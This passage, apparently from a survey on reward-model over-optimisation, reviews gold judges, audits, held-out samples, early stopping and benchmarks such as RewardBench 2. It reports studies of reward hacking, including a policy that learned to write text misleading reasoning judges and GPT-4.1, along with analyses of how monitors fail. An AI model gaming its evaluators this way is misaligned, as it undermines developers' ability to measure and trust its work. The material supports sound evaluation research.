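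The objection to the 2022 experiment concerns how far its results carry over to human judgement. Within the experiment the gold model defines the truth, so the curves validly measure how the proxies diverge from it. But the proxies and the gold model all came from the GPT-3 family, and a small GPT-3 may imitate a large one more easily than it imitates people. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models among the reasons the results might not transfer. They also note that the design omits a second source of failure, the difference between what labellers choose and what people really want. Both problems suggest that over-optimisation against human judgement could be worse than the fitted curves imply.

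Using a gold judge to monitor an actual training run carries a more immediate risk, because the policy may learn to fool both judges at once. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed that this can happen in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They followed the 2022 design, using a 120-billion-parameter open model as the gold judge and training smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its verdicts. Policies trained against judges that gave a score directly showed the familiar rise and fall in gold score. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

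When policies were trained against judges that reasoned before scoring, their gold scores instead kept rising, and rose sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues read the outputs of one such policy, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that it had stopped doing the tasks and was writing text designed to mislead the judge. All of the hundred or so examples they inspected used the same strategy. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against this strategy did not help. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1. With that model as judge, the policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, ahead of several much stronger models.

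The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its verdicts. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's reasoning, the policies again showed the usual pattern of high proxy scores and poor gold scores. The most likely explanation is that a proxy that closely imitates the gold judge also acquires its blind spots, so a policy that finds the proxy's blind spots also finds the gold judge's. Gao and colleagues left this kind of manipulation out of their 2022 study because their models were too weak for it, and warned that their scaling laws might break down when it appeared.

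Even so, the objection applies more to a rising gold score than to a falling one. A shared error tends to raise the gold score along with the proxy, so a rising gold score is poor evidence that there is no over-optimisation. A gold score that falls while the proxy rises is harder to attribute to shared error. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in the gold judge would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. They concede that a judge whose errors change as the policy changes could produce a false decline, for example by marking down a new but harmless style. Their evidence against this is that the late answers had visibly turned into templates.

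Using several gold judges from different companies removes the errors peculiar to any one of them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three, which agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. They measured the share of criteria the training judge had just begun to credit that all three panel members rejected. On medical prompts, this share rose from 39% to 65% over the run when GPT-4o mini was the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a much stronger judge.

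The panel and the training judge still shared a rubric. On medical prompts, the panel preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge 85.8% of the time when Mahmoud and colleagues showed it the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained policy 78.4% of the time. Training had made the answers more complete, but also wordier and less accurate. In the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, about 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, and very little penalised errors or padding. Yang and colleagues' gap has the same limitation, because their two judges also share a rubric. To catch a faulty rubric, an evaluator needs at least one gold score that doesn't use it.

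Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a signal that needs no second judge. They place the rubric in the policy's prompt, draw ten answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as with it. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or almost until the end. The signal needs far less compute than a panel. But they validated it against the panel's rubric-based scores, so there is no evidence yet that it would detect a fault the panel and the rubric share.

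A gold score becomes less reliable when it is also used for selection. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) relates the size of policies and judges to a gold Elo, a rating computed from wins in paired comparisons, and cautions that the learned evaluator that produces this rating also selected the checkpoints. Picking the best of many checkpoints by gold score is a form of best-of-n with the gold model as the proxy. The winning score is then too high because selection favours checkpoints whose scores err upward, an effect known as regressional Goodhart, and correcting it requires a fresh set of judgements.

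Experimenters can also plant errors in the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) injects known biases into the training judge, so the experimenter knows what exploitation would look like and does not need a gold model to reveal it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty graders, reports that in one experiment of this type policies exploited six of the eight planted biases, after between 68 and 478 training steps. Planted biases are good for testing whether a detection method works, but they do not show how many unplanted biases a real judge has. To estimate that, the evaluator still needs people to read the outputs, or a second scorer whose errors have a different origin.

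## What a held-out sample must be held out from

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no method can guarantee finding over-optimisation from training logs alone, even if the logs hold every question, answer and score, along with the policy's parameters at each step. A monitor also needs some information about which answers are correct, which the scores do not supply. Collecting more labels from human readers or second scorers costs money, while a training run produces logs at no extra charge.

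### Two runs with identical records

The proof concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check called a verifier passes or fails each answer. For example, a verifier may run a program against a set of tests and pass it even though it would fail on inputs the tests leave out. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier stays fixed during training and never rejects a correct answer, so its only errors are passing wrong answers. They also assume that the developer has no other data about correctness, but that the record is otherwise complete and includes the gradients.

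Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier passes, and $q$ the share of passed answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that both pass and are correct is $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 70% to 80% while $q$ rises from 20% to 35%, this share falls from 56% to 52%. The average reward equals $p$, so the logged reward rises by 10 points.

Two hypothetical companies carry out the same training run, with the same starting policy, verifier, questions and random numbers. At the first company, every answer the verifier passes is correct. At the second, some of the passed answers are wrong, because customers need something the verifier does not check. In both runs, the policy writes the same answer to the first question, the verifier gives the same verdict, and the algorithm makes the same update, so the next step also starts from identical policies. By induction, the two runs' records are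 identical at every step.

A monitor that computes an alarm from the record must therefore give both companies the same result, which is either a false alarm at the first or a missed fault at the second. Adding randomness does not help, because a monitor that raises the alarm in 90% of runs like the second company's also raises it in 90% of runs like the first's.

Knowing that some passed answers are wrong does little to help a developer identify them. However the passed answers divide into correct and wrong, swapping the two labels leaves the record unchanged, so whatever a monitor concludes about a particular answer is false under one of the two labellings. This also limits attempts to correct the training from the record alone, because a change that makes wrong answers rarer under one labelling makes correct answers rarer under the other. The KL penalty has this weakness because it depends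 only on the policy and its starting point. If training has made the policy favour correct answers more than it did at the start, the penalty pulls it back towards the wrong ones.

The argument applies to graded scores from a fixed reward model as well as to pass/fail verdicts, as long as the developer knows nothing else about quality. Moya and colleagues point out that letting the verifier reject some correct answers does not help, because the cases in the proof remain possible.

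The result is nearly a truism, since data carry no information about a fact that had no influence on them. It rules out only a guarantee that holds whatever the correct answers are, and Moya and colleagues accept that a monitor may succeed on a particular task. On real tasks, people have background knowledge, such as that a page of repeated headings is not the right reply to a question about passwords. This knowledge comes from outside the record, so an evaluator offered a monitor that needs no labels should find out what assumptions about correct answers it relies on.

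### What monitors without labels assume

Some monitors appear to detect over-optimisation without labels for the policy's new outputs. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built one from a reward model's internal representation. Their reward model compresses each question and answer into a short list of numbers before scoring it, and training penalises any information in the list that does not help predict people's preferences. When they trained policies against a standard reward model and compressed the outputs in the same way, most of the over-optimised outputs had numbers far from those of anything the starting policy had written.

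Miao and colleagues turned this observation into an indicator, the Cluster Separation Index. An algorithm sorts the trained policy's outputs into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_n$. If $d_i$ is the distance from the centre of cluster $i$ to the nearest output of the starting policy, and $|C_i|$ is the number of outputs in the cluster, then

$$\text{CSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_i|\, d_i$$

Suppose 200 replies form a single cluster at a distance of 0.3, which gives an index of 60. Later in training, 20 replies move to a new cluster at a distance of 6. The index rises to 54 + 120 = 174, although 90% of the replies have not moved. In one InfoRM experiment, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high when the policy trained against a standard reward model. It remained much lower when the policy trained against InfoRM.

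The indicator relies on the assumption that outputs unlike the starting policy's are bad. If the help desk's drafting model learned to set out router repairs as numbered steps, which its old drafts never used, the index could rise because the replies had improved. The index can also miss a fall in quality. In Wahi's toy example, selection lowers quality by favouring the starting policy's most common output, which the scorer overrates. None of the outputs is new, so a search for outliers would find nothing.

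Miao and colleagues checked the indicator against verdicts from GPT-4, whose instructions listed known signs of over-optimisation: excessive caution, straying from what the user wanted, and repetitive or meaningless text. This is good evidence that outliers coincide with those failures, but little evidence about failures missing from the list. The link also depends on the compressed representation, and they found only weak correlations between outliers and over-optimised outputs in reward models without one.

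Other monitors rely on different assumptions. Moya and colleagues mention some that inspect the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which can work if the reasoning reveals the trick. Another measures how much reasoning the model needs to pass the verifier, and a low figure is suspicious only if cheating takes less reasoning than solving the problem. One method groups answers by their gradients, and people label each group after inspecting examples from it. This method uses correctness labels, but very few, because it assumes that answers with similar gradients are alike in correctness.

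Any of these assumptions may be true of a given task. An evaluator can test them by obtaining correct verdicts for some of the policy's outputs and checking whether the monitor's alarms match those verdicts.

### Random audits

An audit rules out every account of correctness that disagrees with its label. The number of audits a developer needs depends on how rare wrong outputs are. If 5% of accepted outputs are wrong, the chance that $n$ random audits all check correct outputs is $0.95^n$. This is 5.1% for 58 audits and 4.8% for 59, so the developer needs 59 audits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong output. If 1% are wrong, the developer needs 299.

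The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every wrong answer they read. If they overlook 40% of the wrong answers, only 3% of outputs look wrong to them, and the number of audits needed rises from 59 to 99. Audits are therefore less effective when a policy has learned to write plausible mistakes, even though they are more necessary then.

To establish over-optimisation, the evaluator needs to compare error rates, because the starting policy probably produced some wrong answers too. This takes many more labels than finding a single wrong answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, the help desk would need about 430 audits at each of two checkpoints.

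Outputs need not all have the same chance of being audited. Suppose the scorer accepts 1,000 replies, of which 200 are long. The company suspects the long ones, so it audits half of them and a tenth of the short ones. It finds 10 errors among 100 long replies and 2 among 80 short ones. The raw error rate of 12 in 180, or 6.7%, is too high because long replies are over-represented. Each wrong long reply should count as two and each wrong short reply as ten, which gives an estimated 40 errors in 1,000, or 4%. Moya and colleagues use the same weighting in their own estimates. The weighting fails if some kinds of output are never audited, so auditing only the fifty highest-scoring replies cannot give the overall error rate.

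Moya and colleagues tested audits in a small experiment with a half-billion-parameter language model. The model had to replace six digits with two-digit codes and write out the resulting twelve digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO training, the verifier passed 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, up from 69.5%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Before this training, 39% of the model's answers were already wrong but passed the verifier, so a search for outputs unlike the starting policy's would probably have missed the failure.

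They then used audits to correct the training. They estimated from the audited answers which direction of parameter change makes accepted errors more likely, and moved the policy the opposite way. They first removed the part of this correction that would have changed the overall acceptance rate. The verifier passes every correct answer, so with that part removed, any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers. The model reached 97.2% correct answers when they audited every accepted answer, which took 293 audits per run on average, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them, which took 72.

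The task had one obvious shortcut and exact labels, so these numbers don't show how many audits a help desk would need. Removing the acceptance part of the correction mattered less than the theory suggests. Without that part, full auditing led to 98.4% correct answers, though the model improved more slowly at first.

Once audits are used to steer training, they become training data and can no longer serve as a held-out sample. Moya and colleagues measured their final results on separate prompts whose labels were never used in training.

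### Degrees of separation

A labelled case can be held out from the scorer's training, from the policy's training, and from the decisions of the people who choose between versions. A case held out from one of these is not necessarily held out from the others. For example, a public test set may contain questions that no model in the company has trained on, and still lose its value because the team checks the system's score on it every morning and adjusts the system in response.

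New pairs from the same source are the easiest held-out sample to obtain. They show whether the scorer has memorised its training comparisons, provided the developer holds out whole questions rather than individual pairs. If labellers rank four answers to each question, they produce six pairs per question. Suppose the developer holds out a random 10% of all pairs. Each held-out pair shares an answer with four other pairs from the same question, and the chance that none of those four went into training is only 1 in 10,000. If A beat C and C beat B in the training data, the scorer can rank A above B without having learned anything general.

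Held-out questions test whether the scorer works on new prompts, but a prompt can be new in one respect and familiar in another. Moya and colleagues combined 16 rule tables with 64 inputs to make 1,024 tasks, and assigned each one to the training, calibration or test set. They note that the test covers unseen combinations of familiar rules, because the rule tables recur across the sets. The help desk has a similar problem when one router fault produces forty nearly identical tickets in a week. A random split by ticket would put near-copies in both the training and held-out sets, and splitting by date or customer would reduce that overlap.

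Neither kind of sample contains anything the trained policy has written, so neither can replace audits of its current outputs. The evaluator also has to repeat those audits as training continues, because the policy may develop new faults after people have judged its earlier answers.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic compared their final reward model with crowdworkers' preferences on outputs from successively better models. The reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test pairs from the early models, 70% of pairs selected by best-of-n sampling, and 67% of pairs from policies retrained roughly weekly. They attribute the fall to the greater difficulty of telling good answers apart. If so, people would also agree with one another less often on the later pairs, and the scorer need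 not have developed a fault. Measuring human agreement on the same pairs would help to show whether the pairs are harder to judge or the scorer has become less reliable.

A comparison with fresh human judgements can also mislead if people and the scorer judge different things. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots of a policy as it trained. The policy improved, but by much less than the reward model predicted. The crowdworkers held whole conversations with the snapshots, whereas the reward model had scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written. After further comparisons, Bai and colleagues concluded that this difference accounted for a significant part of the shortfall.

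### Two reward models from one set of preferences

Human judgements of each new snapshot are slow to collect, while a held-out scorer can score any number of outputs. To build such scorers, Bai and colleagues randomly split their preference data into two halves and trained separate reward models on each half. They trained policies against the models from the first half only. The models from the second half, which they call test models, scored the policies' outputs throughout training.

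Policies and reward models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one experiment, every policy trained against the largest reward model from the first half. In the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. All seven test models scored every policy, giving 49 curves per experiment. Each reward model has an arbitrary zero point, so the researchers subtracted each model's average score on a common held-out sample before comparing scores.

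In the main run, the training score and the test score agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the training score was higher. The same gap eventually appeared in all such comparisons. Bai and colleagues concluded that reward models become gradually less reliable as the policy reaches higher scores.

Bai and colleagues also concluded that larger reward models are more robust than smaller ones. The best evidence is that policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model. They add that larger test models separated good policies from poor ones more sharply. This is weaker evidence, because a difference in score represents the log-odds that one answer beats another, so a wider gap shows more confident preferences but not necessarily more accurate ones. However, they report that the sharper separation agrees with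 their separate calibration checks.

A widening gap between the two scores does not prove over-optimisation, because quality can still be improving as the gap grows. A sustained fall in the test score is much stronger evidence than a slower rise.

Bai and colleagues warn that the experiments are inconclusive because the two groups of reward models may fail in the same ways. A random split makes this likely because the same crowdworkers judged outputs from the same models in both halves, and the reward models went through the same pretraining. If the help desk split its 10,000 comparisons at random, both reward models would learn the staff's preference for length, and their scores would rise together. The split would expose only errors that depend on which comparisons fell in the first half.

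The company would get a more demanding test by splitting the data into groups whose errors are likely to differ. It could train the first reward model on the busy support staff's choices and the second on choices by senior engineers with time to read. If the scores then diverged, this might be partly because the two groups have a genuine difference of opinion, so the company would need to read some of the outputs on which the reward models disagree.

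Splitting the data also leaves less for the reward model that trains the policy. For helpfulness comparisons, Bai and colleagues fitted a formula in which accuracy rises as 0.015 times the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that is the natural logarithm, halving the data lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. This is a small loss in exchange for a warning signal, but the weaker reward model may also be easier to exploit. A developer can reduce the loss by giving the held-out scorer a smaller share of the data, but that scorer may then be less reliable.

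### Choosing between versions

A held-out sample can lose its independence without any model training on it. Suppose the help desk saves 20 checkpoints of its scorer, all of which would rank 80% of pairs correctly in the long run. It tests them on the same 1,000 held-out pairs and keeps the best. The standard error of each result is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} = 0.0126$$

or about 1.26 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed results lies 1.87 standard errors above the average, so the winner is expected to show about 82.4%. The extra 2.4 points come entirely from choosing the luckiest result.

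With 100 checkpoints the inflation would be about 3.2 points, and with 20 checkpoints and 4,000 pairs it would be 1.2. The calculation assumes the checkpoints' errors are independent, which is unlikely when they come from the same training run and mostly misjudge the same pairs. If their results have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation in the original example falls by half, from 2.4 points to 1.2.

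All 20 checkpoints are equally good here, so choosing the top one does no harm, but it is misleading to report 82.4% as its accuracy or to announce that it beats last month's scorer by two points. A second sample that was not used to choose the checkpoint gives an unbiased figure. Moya and colleagues used separate samples in their experiment, following each run on 8 calibration prompts and reporting final results on 32 others.

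The problem becomes worse when each result influences what the developer tries next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied this in *The reusable holdout*. Standard statistical guarantees assume that the developer fixed the model before looking at the held-out data. After several rounds of testing and adjustment, the model depends on those data, even though it never trained on them directly.

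An extreme example shows how fast the damage can build up. Suppose a team makes 100 scorers that guess at random and tests each on the same 1,000 held-out pairs. Whenever a scorer gets fewer than half the pairs right, the team reverses all its verdicts. The scorers now average about 51.3% on these pairs. A majority vote of all 100 gets about 60% of them right, while its accuracy on new pairs is still 50%. Picking the best single scorer would have given about 54% on the held-out pairs. The vote scores higher because it combines the small amount of information about the held-out labels that the team gained from each test.

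Developers keep the prompt changes, data mixtures and settings that raise the held-out score, and discard the rest. Some of those changes are real improvements and others raise the score only by chance. Once developers have used the held-out score to choose the changes, they cannot use it to tell the two apart.

Dwork and colleagues proposed limiting how much each test reveals about the held-out data. Their method compares a model's result on the training data with its result on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst receives only the training result. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the analyst receives the held-out result with random noise added. Most tests then reveal almost nothing about the held-out data, so the analyst can run many more of them on the same sample. The method still allows only a limited number of large differences before the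 analyst needs new data.

This suits a series of scorers, because each has an accuracy on training pairs and on held-out pairs. It is less suited to monitoring a policy for over-optimisation, because the training log contains the proxy score but no measure of true quality to compare with the audits. A simpler practice is to keep one sample for everyday decisions and another that a separate person opens only before a release. The team should also record how often it uses each sample, because accuracy figures become less reliable as the same sample is reused.

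### Stopping when the held-out score falls

A developer can track a held-out score during training and use it to decide when to stop. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stopping rule for computing platforms that run training jobs for many customers. The platform periodically evaluates each job on a quality measure that the policy does not optimise. After two consecutive declines, it ends the job, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the processors to another customer.

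Zhang and colleagues tested the rule only in simulation, using artificial quality curves for 200 jobs, 80% of which used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 60% of those runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the other 40%, it rose to the end. The platform received a noisy quality score after every 15% of a run and had to detect declines from these scores.

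| Stopping rule | Share of stopped runs truly in decline | Share of declining runs stopped | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive declines in held-out quality | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop every RLHF run at 65% of its length | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The training loss was a poor guide because it levelled off at a similar point in both kinds of run. Stopping every run at 65% saved the most computing time of the three methods, so it might have seemed the best choice to a platform measuring only efficiency. Stopping after two consecutive declines reduced the share of computing time spent on runs past their peak from 34.5% to 26.9%.

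The reported false-alarm rates are probably too low. A rule that stops every RLHF run must stop all the healthy ones, so its false-alarm rate should be 100%. The reported 64.5% would make sense if the calculation also counted the platform's other jobs as healthy runs. If so, the rate for two consecutive declines would be about 2.3% among healthy RLHF runs alone, which is still low.

The rule became gradually less accurate as noise increased. The noise is measured on the same scale as the quality score, which fell by 0.10 to 0.30 after the peak in declining runs. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, 91.3% of stopped runs were truly in decline, and the rule caught 88.9% of declining runs. At 0.12, these figures fell to 81.1% and 69.6%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that two declines would be too weak a test at noise levels above 0.15. They also warn that real evaluation errors may be correlated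 from one checkpoint to the next, which their simulation does not model.

A more serious limitation is that every healthy run in the simulation keeps improving until the end, whereas real training often levels off. On a plateau, successive scores differ only by noise, and any three of them have a one in six chance of being in descending order. A run with constant quality therefore has a 52% chance of showing two consecutive declines over six evaluations, the number a 15% interval allows, and a 97% chance over twenty. Stopping such a run loses little, since it would not have improved further, but the alarm would not be evidence of over-optimisation.

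Zhang and colleagues found that evaluating after every 5% of a run saved 24.1% of the planned computing time, compared with 9.9% at 15% intervals and 0.7% at 30% intervals. They recommend frequent evaluation for this reason, but their results for these intervals do not include false alarms. Requiring more declines before stopping a run means that fewer runs are stopped. With 15% intervals, a run that peaks at 65% has only two evaluations left, at 75% and 90%, so a rule that needs three declines often comes too late. In the simulation, that rule stopped 57 runs instead of 93, and a rule that needed four declines stopped only 2.

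A developer could reduce false alarms by also requiring the score to fall below its previous best by more than noise would cause. Using the same held-out questions at each evaluation also helps, because differences in difficulty between questions then cancel out. Zhang and colleagues chose the simpler rule because platform operators can easily understand it, and they say the main test still needed is to replay the rule on records of real training runs.

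The rule also works only if the held-out score falls when true quality falls. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies against reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose as the policies learned to mislead it, so a stopping rule based on that judge would have let training continue. Even when the rule works, it saves the checkpoint with the highest of several noisy scores, so the developer needs a different sample to measure that checkpoint's quality.

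## Choosing test segments and making them large enough

An evaluator who reports only one figure for a held-out sample can miss a fault, even if the sample is free of leakage. Suppose 90% of the help desk's test pairs are in English and 10% are in Spanish. A new version of the scorer raises accuracy on the English pairs from 85% to 86% but lowers it on the Spanish pairs from 80% to 71%, which means 45% more mistakes on Spanish pairs. Overall accuracy is 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 80 = 84.5% before the change and 0.9 × 86 + 0.1 × 71 = 84.5% after it.

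If each segment $k$ keeps its share $w_k$ of the test set, the change in overall accuracy is the weighted sum of the changes in the segments:

$$\Delta A = \sum_k w_k \, \Delta a_k$$

A drop in accuracy on a tenth of the cases lowers total accuracy by only a tenth as much. If Spanish pairs make up a tenth of the test set and English accuracy stays level, a team that investigates only when the total falls by two points won't look into the Spanish pairs until their accuracy has dropped by 20 points.

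### What each kind of segment can expose

The most common way to segment a test set is by subject. A scorer trained mostly on comparisons about billing may not have learned enough about networks to identify a wrong answer, and separate test results for the two subjects will show this.

Segmenting the test set by language or writer group exposes rules of thumb that work for most people but fail for some. For example, a scorer may have learned that fluent, well-organised text is usually good. It would then score a careful writer with imperfect grammar too low and someone who has memorised polished paragraphs too high.

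A segment can represent the tastes of individual users. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which the preferred answer follows what a particular user wanted and the rejected answer deliberately ignores it. The best scorer tested, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the preferred answer in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. The general-purpose scorers did not see the user's history in this test, so they had to rely on wishes that most people share or on differences in general quality. Human annotators did find some differences in quality, giving the rejected answers average helpfulness ratings of 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred ones.

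Segmenting a test set by the source of each output shows whether a scorer favours text from certain models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 977 prompts, each answered by eight language models. It compared the ranks that each reward model gave to the eight answers, because raw scores from different reward models are not comparable. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu ranked answers from their own family slightly higher than other reward models did, and the preference remained when the reward models were separated by training data. A help desk that switched its drafting model to one from the scorer's own family might therefore see scores rise even if the replies were no better.

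Score ranges matter because best-of-n and reinforcement learning both favour high-scoring outputs. A scorer that reliably separates good drafts from terrible ones may be little better than chance at ranking the top few, the only ones customers would receive. Random errors alone make the highest-scoring outputs worse on average than their scores suggest, so it is more useful to compare the same score range at two dates. Something has changed if senior engineers accepted 90% of the replies scoring above 2.5 in March but 75% of them in June.

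Segmenting a test set by date can reveal changes in what customers ask or in what counts as a correct answer. An average over several years would hide these changes.

### Building RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has separate segments, called domains, for different subjects and kinds of mistake. About 70% of the final prompts come from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot exchanges that users agreed to share. Malik and colleagues used classifiers and their own reading to judge each prompt's quality and assign it to a domain. This gave them about 3,000 prompts, which further checks reduced to 1,865. The safety prompts come from CoCoNot, an existing set of requests that a model should sometimes decline, and the researchers wrote the prompts for the smallest domain.

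They then made sure that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty widely used tests of language models. Developers often want to know whether a reward model's good score predicts good results for the policy it trains. If the reward model and the policy were tested on the same questions, a correlation between their scores might only reflect the shared questions. The check did not cover the training sets of reward models. Unreleased prompts are unlikely to appear there, but this becomes more likely once the test set is public.

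Malik and colleagues collected answers from 20 language models and, in five of the six domains, grouped one right answer with three wrong ones. A scorer gets a point if it rates the right answer highest, so the expected score from guessing is 25%, compared with 50% for pairs. This leaves more room between guessing and the best scorers. The domains differ in how the researchers determined which answer was right.

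| Domain | Prompts | What separates right from wrong | Basis for the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, often small | Agreement between two language models, with spot checks |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program, then a person |
| Maths | 183 | The result | Majority vote among model answers, then a person |
| Safety | 450 | Correct refusal or compliance | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then a person |
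| Focus | 495 | Whether the answer addresses the question asked | The way the researchers produced the answers |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers against incorrect ones | Manual checks |

For the factuality domain, GPT-4o first sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then chose the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed. This filter removes many bad labels, but it probably also removes some of the hardest cases, and it cannot remove errors that both models make. When Malik and colleagues later tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge, it scored only 73.3% on this domain, although its earlier choices had matched every label. The judging instructions were different, which suggests that a model's factual judgements can depend heavily on how it is prompted.

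Some of the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, and the others came from models told to insert subtle errors. The ordinary mistakes were harder for reward models to detect. The published domain mixes the two kinds because using only ordinary mistakes would have left fewer test cases. A similar segment built from planted errors is likely to overstate the scorer's accuracy.

In the precise-instruction domain, all four answers to a prompt came from the same model so that their general quality would be similar. Otherwise, a brilliant answer that broke the constraint might be better than a poor one that obeyed it. A program checked the constraint, and a person confirmed that obeying it had not spoiled the answer. In the maths domain, automatic comparison of answers often failed over rounding, units or long explanations, so the researchers checked every case by hand. For the focus domain, a language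 model slightly rewrote each prompt so that answers to the new version would miss the point of the original. The researchers verified this method but did not check every case.

The ties domain uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A scorer should rate every correct colour above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose it gives red 3.0, green 1.2 and brown 1.0. The order is right, but red scores 1.8 points above green, while green scores only 0.2 above brown. A policy trained against this scorer would gain more by always saying "red" than by avoiding brown.

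### The same average from different strengths

These scores come from the RewardBench 2 paper. The first and third scorers are reward models, and the other two are general-purpose language models used as judges.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.4 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
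| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 74.1 | 82.7 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 89.8 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 |

INF-ORM and Claude Opus 4 have the same average score, but Claude scores almost nine points higher on factuality and INF-ORM scores seven points higher on safety. A developer choosing between them should compare their scores in the domain that matters most for the product.

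INF-ORM scored 96.4% on safety but only 41.9% on precise instructions. Part of this 54.5-point gap comes from how the test's wrong answers were produced. The wrong answers for precise instructions came from strong models and are similar in quality to the right answer, whereas some of the wrong safety answers came from weak models or from models that the researchers had tricked into complying. A low score in one domain is therefore better evidence of a weakness when other scorers do well in that domain. Skywork scored 66.3% on the same precise instructions, so a learned scorer can do much better than INF-ORM did. Even so, a help desk that needs replies under 100 words should count the words with a program, which won't misjudge the length.

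The reported average gives each domain equal weight, so a prompt in the ties domain counts almost five times as much as one in the focus domain. Weighting INF-ORM's results by the number of prompts in each domain would raise its average from 76.5 to about 81, because its weakest domain is one of the smallest. Neither average is more correct in general. A company that wants to predict performance on its own traffic should weight each kind of question by its share of that traffic.

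Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, and two of them had similar averages but very different scores on individual segments. They started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and trained it on two collections of preferences, Tulu and Skywork. The best Tulu model averaged 63.5% and the best Skywork model averaged 66.7%. The Skywork model scored higher on focus (93.7% against 71.3%) but lower on factuality (62.9% against 74.3%). A team that looked only at the average would have chosen the Skywork model, even though it was much worse at recognising false statements. Training on both collections kept most of each advantage, with 88.9% on focus and 73.3% on factuality.

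A public test set can become a target for optimisation. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench, which appeared in 2024. The format explains some of this drop, because the right answer now has to outscore three wrong ones. A model that scored the right answer above each wrong one 90% of the time would rank it first only 73% of the time, if the three comparisons were independent.

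More specific evidence comes from the correlation between the two tests, which was weaker for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues trained themselves. They take this as a sign of potential "metric capture", meaning that developers had begun to optimise for the first RewardBench. Their suspicion is reasonable but unproven, because other developers' models also differ more from one another in design and training data, which could weaken the correlation even if nobody had optimised for the test.

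### Essay scores by country and group

Some of the longest-running segment comparisons for a deployed scoring model concern e-rater, an essay scorer made by the American testing organisation ETS. It measures features such as grammatical errors, vocabulary and organisation, and combines them using weights that ETS fits to human scores. ETS began using e-rater in 2008 on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. By ETS's count, candidates wrote more than 1.3 million GRE essays in 2012.

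*The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) collects ETS's summaries of its studies. One study before the launch covered more than 750,000 essays from 2006 and 2007. Candidates wrote an "issue" essay, taking a position, and an "argument" essay, criticising somebody else's reasoning. The average e-rater and human scores differed by only 0.01 standard deviations on issue essays and 0.02 on argument essays. Such small differences were to be expected, because fitting e-rater's weights to human scores makes the two averages agree on the training essays.

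ETS allowed e-rater's scores to differ from human scores by up to 0.15 standard deviations overall and 0.10 for any group. Two groups exceeded the group limit. E-rater's scores were as much as 0.60 standard deviations above the human scores on issue essays from China, and as much as 0.18 below them on argument essays by African American candidates.

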